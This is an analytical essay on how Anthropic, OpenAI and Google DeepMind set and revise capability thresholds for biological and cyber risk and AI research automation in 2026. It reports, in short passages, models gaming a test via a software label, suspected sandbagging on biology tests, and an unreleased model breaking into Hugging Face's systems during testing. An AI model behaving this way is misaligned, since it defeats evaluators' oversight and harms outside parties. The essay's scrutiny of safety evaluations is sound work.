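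What the threshold requires is also somewhat unclear. In April Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave these groups "significant help" by making them more productive. Anthropic had meant a much larger change, comparable to having a world-leading expert always available. It had updated the threshold by the time of its August *Risk Report* (2026).

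OpenAI's evidence is more numerical, but its tests also have weaknesses. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra with four tests that ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. It came closest on a test of viral packaging used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 and GPT-6 Sol 0.534, so the test barely separates the models, though none has saturated it. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. It retired an older test partly because some versions of the model had used a label in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

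Outside assessments of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, disagree. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability, with no distinct step up. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed on them, which researchers call sandbagging. His evidence is suggestive at best, but OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected under adversarial test conditions. A low score is good evidence that a model is below a threshold only if the model performed as well as it could, so possible sandbagging weakens the case that the higher biology thresholds remain uncrossed.

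### Cyberattacks on well-defended systems

The cyber findings changed faster. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. A High model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating operations against reasonably well-defended targets. By July, all three GPT-5.6 models had this rating. OpenAI kept them below Critical, its highest level, because in tests they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

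A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

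Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol.

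Stronger evidence came from tests on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or direct its research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

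The outside evidence was less conclusive. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The browser and operating system in OpenAI's tests also may not amount to "many" critical systems. Still, OpenAI's decision to apply the higher rating is more credible because it had a commercial reason to prefer the lower one.

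Later results support the rating. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute tested versions without the public models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results measure underlying ability, not what an ordinary user could get the models to do. The test clearly distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from both Astra models, but success rates are now too high to show much further improvement.

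In late September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High rather than Critical. On the version of ExploitBench with recent flaws, Sol succeeded at most 5.5 percent of the time and Luna not at all. More models reached Critical in November. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports a Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, and thezvi quotes its finding that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are Critical. Critical is the framework's highest level, and he suggests that OpenAI may need a higher one to keep testing for.

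Anthropic's cyber findings are hard to compare with these. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April largely because of the model's cyber skills, but said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. It says Mythos 5.2 is below Tier 2 of its cyber scale, which would require the model to operate fully autonomously, develop new attack methods and adapt to keep its access. thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 has nearly saturated ExploitBench, and again asks what result would have changed the company's mind.

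General capability does not readily explain the different ratings. An index from the research group Epoch AI scores GPT-6.2 Astra about the same as Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. One model may be better at hacking than the other, or Tier 2 may be a harder standard to meet than Critical. A single list of the companies' own verdicts would reflect differences in thresholds as well as differences in models.

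### Models without a comparable finding

Google DeepMind's framework separates a warning from a crossing more explicitly, by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level. Models that reach an alert threshold get closer scrutiny. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for helping people with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution. That November the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but no critical capability level. These findings are at least a year old, so they are poor evidence about Google's current models.

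For some models, there is no finding. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025 without publishing a conclusion about whether it had crossed a biology or cyber threshold. Outsiders can test a model like this, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it if a later test gives a worrying result. Companies with safety frameworks also have gaps in what they publish. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

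Models with uncertain capabilities make it harder to show that a condition is saturated. Suppose developers have confirmed a crossing for 12 of 20 models, cannot rule one out for five, and have published nothing about the other three. P(C) could then be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. Ignoring capability could therefore overstate the share of dangerous models by anywhere from zero to 40 percentage points. Better tests of the eight uncertain models would narrow that range, but adding precautionary safeguards would not.

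### Which thresholds still separate models

The table covers recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the fullest published findings.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Models below it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower (CB-1 or High) | Mythos 5.1; GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families as a precaution | None of these | Saturated in practice |
| Biology, higher (CB-2 or Critical) | None | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2; GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Uncrossed, but evidence disputed |
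| Cyber, OpenAI High | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 families | None of these | Saturated |
| Cyber, OpenAI Critical | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Separates models |
| Cyber, Anthropic Tier 2 | None | Mythos 5.2 | Uncrossed, but standard unclear |

The higher biology thresholds do not distinguish between these models either, but if the developers' judgments are right, all of the models fall below them. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement does distinguish between its newest models, since GPT-6.2 Astra has reached it and GPT-6.2 Sol has not.

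The lower biology threshold is mainly about misuse, so every frontier model crossing it would not by itself reduce a definition that requires both capability and misalignment to misalignment alone. OpenAI's Critical cyber level is closer to the kind of threshold the definition needs, because the company's safeguards for Astra address harmful actions the model might take without a malicious user.

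Another Anthropic threshold fits the definition even better. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system could plausibly take actions that made a later catastrophe much more likely. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview and some of its earlier models met this description. The threshold depends partly on how people use a model, so the same model could fall below it if they gave it less access.

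An analyst can treat the capability condition as saturated for Anthropic's most capable models under the company's own threshold, as long as people keep using them in this way. She cannot yet do so for OpenAI's models under OpenAI's Critical level, but they are approaching it quickly. GPT-6 Sol was below that level in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol reached it less than two months later.

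## How developers have rewritten their thresholds

Developers write their own capability thresholds, so they can change whether a model is above a threshold by revising it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs, sometimes when one of their own models was close to a threshold. Threshold drift is a change in what a threshold requires, by rewording or reinterpretation, as models approach or pass it.

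Drift can make a saturated condition look informative again. Suppose all 20 models in the earlier example are above the capability threshold and four are misaligned. The developers then rewrite the threshold so that only six models are above it, two of them misaligned. P(C) falls from 100 to 30 percent and P(D) from 20 to 10 percent, although every model is as dangerous as before. Someone who didn't know about the rewrite would think the risk had halved. An analyst can avoid this mistake by also classifying models under the old wording.

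### A test for threshold drift

Developers have clarified ambiguous thresholds, split one threshold into two with different safeguards, raised or narrowed thresholds so that fewer models meet them, and dropped some thresholds altogether. They may also replace a threshold with a requirement to argue that a model is safe, in which case a capability result alone doesn't settle whether it is.

These labels are a poor guide to whether a change weakened the policy. A clarification raises a threshold if the developer chooses the stricter reading, and a split can postpone expensive safeguards until a model reaches the upper line. A more useful test is whether the change would alter the verdict on an existing or imminent model when there is no new evidence about harm.

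Suppose the threshold on a hypothetical capability scale is 60 and the newest model scores 65. If the developer raises the threshold to 70, the model no longer exceeds it. This is worrying drift unless the developer has learned something about harm, for instance from a trial in which people using the model still could not make a weapon. If the best model scores 40 and nothing much stronger is on the way, the same change doesn't affect which models exceed the threshold, and the developer may simply have found a better place to set it.

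The test detects both tightening and loosening of a threshold, so an analyst also has to note the direction of the change. It covers only which models are above the threshold, so it misses cases where a developer keeps the threshold but promises to do less about the models above it, which may matter more.

Reinterpreting a threshold is harder to spot than rewording it because it leaves no record in the text. If the Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-5 is right, OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating within months of release, apparently without changing the threshold's wording.

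| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Introduced AI Safety Levels |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Set four levels for each risk |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Clarified testing rules and doubled the interval between tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Cut four levels to two and dropped persuasion |
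| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrowed a security requirement |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | "Sharpened" its critical levels |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added lower, "tracked" levels |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Strengthened outside review |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |

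### Anthropic's revisions up to 2025

Anthropic later found that it could not apply some rules in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as written. The policy's tests were supposed to leave a margin, based on a sixfold increase in scale, to give Anthropic some warning before a model became dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy, which represented work that takes an expert two to eight hours, with tests it thought were better. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first.

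These admissions are good evidence that the early thresholds were partly guesswork, as defenders of the later revisions argue. Version 2.0 resolved the ambiguities and allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, after Anthropic had finished one round three days late. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and none of them would clearly have changed the conclusion about a model.

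Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic said these changes clarified which abilities would require more than its ASL-3 safeguards. The new weapons threshold almost certainly didn't change how any model was classified at the time, since even in November 2026 Anthropic had not placed any model above its upper biology threshold. But it established which safeguards the next model would need, so Anthropic could apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and reserve stricter measures for a model that reached the new threshold.

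The same version committed Anthropic to re-evaluating its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. This is reasonable because a developer learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, but it also means that Anthropic reconsiders its thresholds when moving them would be most convenient.

Version 2.2 changed what a threshold requires, not the threshold itself. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The old text already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covers. The new text excluded sophisticated insiders generally, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. The revision changed no finding about capability, and Anthropic called it minor. Perhaps it was, but it made the standard somewhat easier to meet, and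 it took effect in the month when the company first had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 replaced

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Earlier versions tied each capability level to safeguards that Anthropic had to put in place before a model reached it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret the old policy as implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable, and they found that the new one drops that language. The new policy also no longer describes safety levels far beyond current models. The old one had specified safeguards two levels ahead, which Anthropic came to regard as "overly rigid".

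The new policy distinguishes what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The policy now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, and that developers at certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will strive to advance these recommendations, but it does not promise to meet them alone.

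Two new kinds of document partly make up for this. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and some internal ones, and explains why Anthropic decided to go ahead with them. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

Because version 3.0 changed so much at once, the test gives different results for different thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, the existing safeguards stayed in place and no verdict changed. For AI research, the rewrite looks like worrying drift. Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, once a model crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. On February 10 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said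 that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the promise attached to it.

It would probably have been even harder to show that a stronger successor to Opus 4.6 fell below the old threshold, so the change plausibly affected whether an imminent model counted as crossing it. Anthropic did not justify the change with evidence that such a model would be less harmful than it had thought. But the company had already volunteered to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it continued to do part of the work that an affirmative case would have involved.

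The rewrite was stricter in another area. Version 3.0 added the "high-stakes sabotage" threshold for models with extensive access to sensitive assets. By April, Mythos Preview and some earlier models were above this threshold, which had not existed at the start of the year. The consequences are fairly light, though. Anthropic has to describe such a model's capabilities and how it monitors the model.

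Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic gives no reason in the new policy, and suggest that it may have come to think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Cyber operations had never had a formal threshold, only a note that Anthropic was actively assessing them, so removing them did not change whether any model had passed one. The timing was still bad, because two months later Anthropic had to go outside its own policy when it decided to withhold Mythos Preview.

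### The novel-weapons threshold

In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. It said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

The result of the test depends on how one reads the old wording. Read literally, "significant help" covered Mythos Preview and many other models, as Anthropic had conceded in April, and Anthropic cited no new evidence about harm when its revision moved them below the threshold. But if Anthropic always meant the much larger change it described, these models were below the threshold both before and after the revision. For an analyst using this threshold as her capability condition, the choice of reading could move P(C) for recent frontier models from nearly 100 percent to zero.

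Anthropic's account of what it meant is believable. A threshold for exceptional danger would have been useless if many ordinary models had crossed it, and the company pointed out the problem itself before it changed the text. Anthropic also lists the revision at the front of its August risk report, next to the updated threshold for AI research. But outsiders have only the company's word for what it originally intended. If the first version had included an example of help that fell just short of the threshold, they could have checked the new wording against it.

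### OpenAI's second framework and the promised third

OpenAI's first framework rated each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical, and applies them to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The lower ratings had mostly been used to record progress, not to trigger safeguards, so removing them reduced protection only slightly, but the framework no longer records changes in capability below High.

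OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI will now track a capability only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company planned to deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by watching for misuse after release.

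In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society as a whole has to respond to much of the problem of AI persuasion, but did not think that excused OpenAI from tracking it. He quoted the original Critical level for persuasion, which described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argued that a model with that ability could do severe harm, and that terms of service would be a weak defence if the model itself was trying to manipulate people.

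The test is inconclusive here, partly because the revision ended OpenAI's persuasion ratings. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion shortly before the revision, so no released model lost a High rating. Without further ratings, it is hard to say whether a later model would have earned one.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review by ailabwatch, found the second framework clearer than the first about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the review said the framework gave little indication of how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and so was not "much of a commitment". On the forum LessWrong, the review added that the High level for cybersecurity was vague and the Critical level sounded extremely high. GPT-6 Astra reached that Critical level less than 17 months later, though the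 level may well have been too high to give enough warning.

On August 18, 2026, while Astra's rating was still undecided, OpenAI announced another revision of its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* linked the decision to models approaching or reaching the Critical levels in a document that mostly dated from 2023. A second cause was a breach during testing, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had underestimated the model and so was not running the monitoring that might have caught it.

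OpenAI's wording was milder. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and better reflect future models and their environments. The company had already added requirements beyond those in the framework. For instance, it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This uses additional computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored.

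Two weeks after this announcement, OpenAI applied the existing threshold to Astra and declared that the model had crossed it. The company could have waited and judged Astra under the new text. Drift did not happen in this case, although one would expect it when such an announcement comes with a model already at the threshold.

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework, though it has released parts of its new approach separately. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for the arguments it wants before large training runs. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from research to public release. When the new version appears, anyone can apply the test by checking whether GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol would still be Critical. If not,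 OpenAI should be able to point to evidence that their cyber skills are less dangerous than it believed.

### Google DeepMind's critical levels

For version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. The purpose, at least, was to narrow the definitions. The company also added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies made opposite decisions about much the same risk, which suggests that the evidence left a lot of room for judgment.

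Under a broader definition, Gemini 3 Pro might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity in November 2025, not just the alert threshold. This matters less than it would at a company that waits until a model reaches a critical level to apply safeguards, because Google DeepMind says it applies them earlier.

The change it announced for version 3.1, in April 2026, added tracked capability levels below the critical ones in some domains. Adding a lower level does not by itself move any model across a critical one, so version 3.1 easily passes the test on this point.

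### Does a threshold bind a company that can rewrite it?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has caused the sharpest dispute. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included it in a list of reasons to distrust the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the list. Calvin complained that the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Critics argue that a promise does not restrain a company that can withdraw it when keeping it becomes burdensome.

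Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including the delay to Mythos and very aggressive filtering of biology questions. The delay is evidence of restraint, but Anthropic's policy did not require it, so it does not show that a written threshold can constrain the company. The filters are better evidence that it can, because the policy required safeguards of that kind.

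Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund summarise the case for this change by saying that no single developer controls the overall risk, and that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky also argued that some of the strongest security standards are not currently achievable.

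Anthropic had another reason, more directly related to drift. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Its thresholds had also proved more ambiguous than it expected, which made it easier for that incentive to influence the verdict. Attaching milder consequences to a crossing should make the company's reports about its models more honest.

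Later events fit both this argument and the critics'. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its remaining AI research threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on its current models. A company that faced a pause might have found reasons to delay that declaration. But under version 3.0 the declaration mainly commits Anthropic to pursuing goals on its own roadmap, so a critic can reply that Anthropic was honest because the declaration required so little of the company.

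Williams and Freund at first disliked the update but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and followed through, but it would then have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and relied on an escape clause about what competitors were doing, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more. They had doubted that it would ever pause anyway.

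Their objections are still substantial. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. Governments would not react the same way to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and some may copy the weaker promises without the additional reporting. If Anthropic believes competition prevents it from acting alone, its own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation than it has.

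The defenders are right that some early thresholds needed rewriting. No developer could have kept to a sixfold margin without knowing how to measure it. But that argument does not justify removing the lower AI research threshold. Anthropic had found it hard to say whether its models were below that threshold, which is a reason to test them better or to assume a crossing as a precaution, as the company had done with biology. The case for the removal rests instead on competition and incentives, which may be good reasons to accept a risk.

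Someone other than the developer could decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.2 took a step toward this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why this might help. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the AI research threshold. METR could not overrule Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

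Laws do not yet settle the matter either. Safety frameworks were a model for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, but both companies now publish a separate document to show that they comply. OpenAI (2026) says its document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation and includes internal practices that the law does not require. OpenAI can presumably change those practices without breaking the law. Calvin similarly complained that Anthropic's compliance document contains nothing binding on the models a company uses internally.

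In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds that would apply to every developer and suggested basing them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A number leaves less room for reinterpretation than a phrase like "significant help", although OpenAI expects that applying the standards will still take judgment and that limits will change as safety methods improve. Sharing the thresholds would be the larger advantage, because a company that wanted to change one would first have to persuade its competitors.

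## Thresholds measured against human experts

Developers often define capability thresholds by comparison with people, such as whether a model can help a novice, do an expert's job or match a whole research team. These comparisons are most useful when a model's ability is close to the human level in question, and they become less informative as models improve beyond it.

Most of these difficulties have arisen with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, the company declared that it had met the threshold. In a system card dated one day earlier, it had judged that its newest model did not meet it.

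### Novices, experts and whole teams

Thresholds for weapons usually depend on how much a model helps novices, meaning people with little training. Anthropic's lower biology threshold and OpenAI's High level are both of this kind. Researchers call this help uplift, and measure it as the difference between what people can do with the model and without it. Measuring novice uplift suits threats that have been limited by a shortage of skill. Suppose 1,000 people could already make a certain weapon, and ten million others have enough education to try. A model that brings even one in 1,000 of those others up to the same level adds 10,000 possible attackers, while a model that helps only the original 1,000 adds none.

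A novice study can barely measure further improvement once nearly everyone who uses the model succeeds. If 19 out of 20 novices already succeed, a far better model can raise that to only 20.

Whether a model can replace an expert is a natural standard for work, because employers know what a job involves and what it costs them. Expert scores also make test results easier to interpret, as the experts' average did for Mythos Preview's virology score. But if the best expert on some test scores 60 percent and two models score 80 and 95, human experience is little help in judging how much more dangerous the stronger model is, because no two people have ever differed in that way.

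Some threats would take more than one talented person to carry out, so some thresholds compare models with teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in April, covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". Anthropic is concerned about fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now it evaluates only AI research, because it thinks this field probably suits current models best and is easier to assess than the others, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats.

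A team comparison is very hard to run as an experiment. A company would need a second research staff as good as its first, and would have to keep one of the two from using AI for perhaps a year. Surveys, benchmark trends and forecasts are much cheaper, so developers rely on them instead.

### Tasks that people cannot do without AI

Measuring uplift requires people who will work without the model, and they are becoming harder to find. People who rely heavily on AI have a good reason to avoid a study that will sometimes forbid it. In early 2025, METR (2026) found that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. In a later study, some of the same developers took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less. The confidence intervals for both later estimates included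 zero. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks that selection kept out of the experiment.

Even willing participants may be unable to provide a useful comparison. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in two exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said they could not possibly have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise. If they were right, an unaided group given the same 16 hours would mostly have failed, and would mostly fail again in a test of the next model. The comparisons would show that both models help a great deal, but not which helps more.

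These answers are beliefs about something that did not happen, and such beliefs are often wrong. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI speeds up their work, and it regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. The most severe problem with surveys is that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

Without a comparison group, evaluators can ask specialists to estimate how long the work would have taken. The graders estimated 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, which is 120 hours at eight hours a day, or 7.5 times the 16 hours in the participants' question. An advantage of this estimate is that it can keep rising after an unaided group can no longer finish the work. But it is not a measurement, and graders have less evidence to base it on as the work moves further from anything people do by themselves.

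Grading quality gets harder too. Anthropic described the model's failures of judgment as "subtle yet pervasive". For example, the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new a minor variation was. A grader has to know the literature well to notice mistakes like these, and fewer people will be able to if later models make subtler ones. The graders still found these faults, and they gave low scores for feasibility.

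METR's best-known measure also uses human time as its unit. It gives models longer and longer software tasks, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. By February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten all previous results, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that it was getting hard for the tests to keep up. The method needs tasks that the best models often fail, and those tasks become expensive. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take five years of expert labour, and the developer might well release another model before they finished.

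Month-long tasks may soon be too short to test frontier models. According to METR's account in the Mythos 5.2 card, the model solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. It also nearly saturates a long internal task, of which earlier models solved between half and three-quarters. thezvi complains that METR seems able to run few tests of its own and relies on something close to anecdote. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

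### From entry-level researchers to the pace of progress

In October 2024, Anthropic added an AI research threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. The company split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with more efficient use of it.

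The lower level compared AI with a single junior expert. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, leaving a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April it clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

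The April policy gives two ways to meet the threshold, and either one is enough:

- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- **Pace.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to new staff or more computing power.

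The replacement threshold still compares models with humans, but the standard has risen from one entry-level researcher to the entire research staff. A model that could do the work of every entry-level researcher at Anthropic would still not meet it if it could not do the work of the senior researchers.

The pace test measures how much faster the whole company is moving, whatever mix of people and models is responsible, so it doesn't require a model to match anyone. According to Zinner, by November Anthropic was also comparing its current pace with the fastest extended progress it had seen without significant AI help. If the pace has to be double both the earlier baseline and this one, the addition can only have made the test harder to meet.

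### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

A footnote in the April policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If a developer in an ordinary year uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of its models grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, so the effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

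Now suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, and that this lets them fit two years of algorithmic improvement into one. Efficiency grows ninefold, but the company still buys computing power at the old rate, so effective scale grows 3 × 9 = 27 times. In terms of ordinary years, that is

log 27 / log 9 = 1.5

Doubling productivity has therefore made progress only one and a half times as fast. To reach 81 with the same growth in computing power, researchers would need a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three years' worth of gains in one year. Even this is optimistic about productivity, because researchers need computing power as well as time for their experiments, and they may find the remaining improvements harder to discover.

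There is a similar gap between writing code and doing research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa estimated what this implied for a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

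so researchers would get nearly three times as much done. Kwa presented this as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. It is also sensitive to the share of time spent coding, since the same formula gives only about 1.9 if that share was 30 percent.

In Anthropic's example, if algorithmic progress sped up by the full factor of 2.8, overall progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore fall just short of doubling the pace of progress.

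The gap is even wider in staff's ratings of themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the average was about half that. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into the informal polls and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

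### What Anthropic and METR found in August's data

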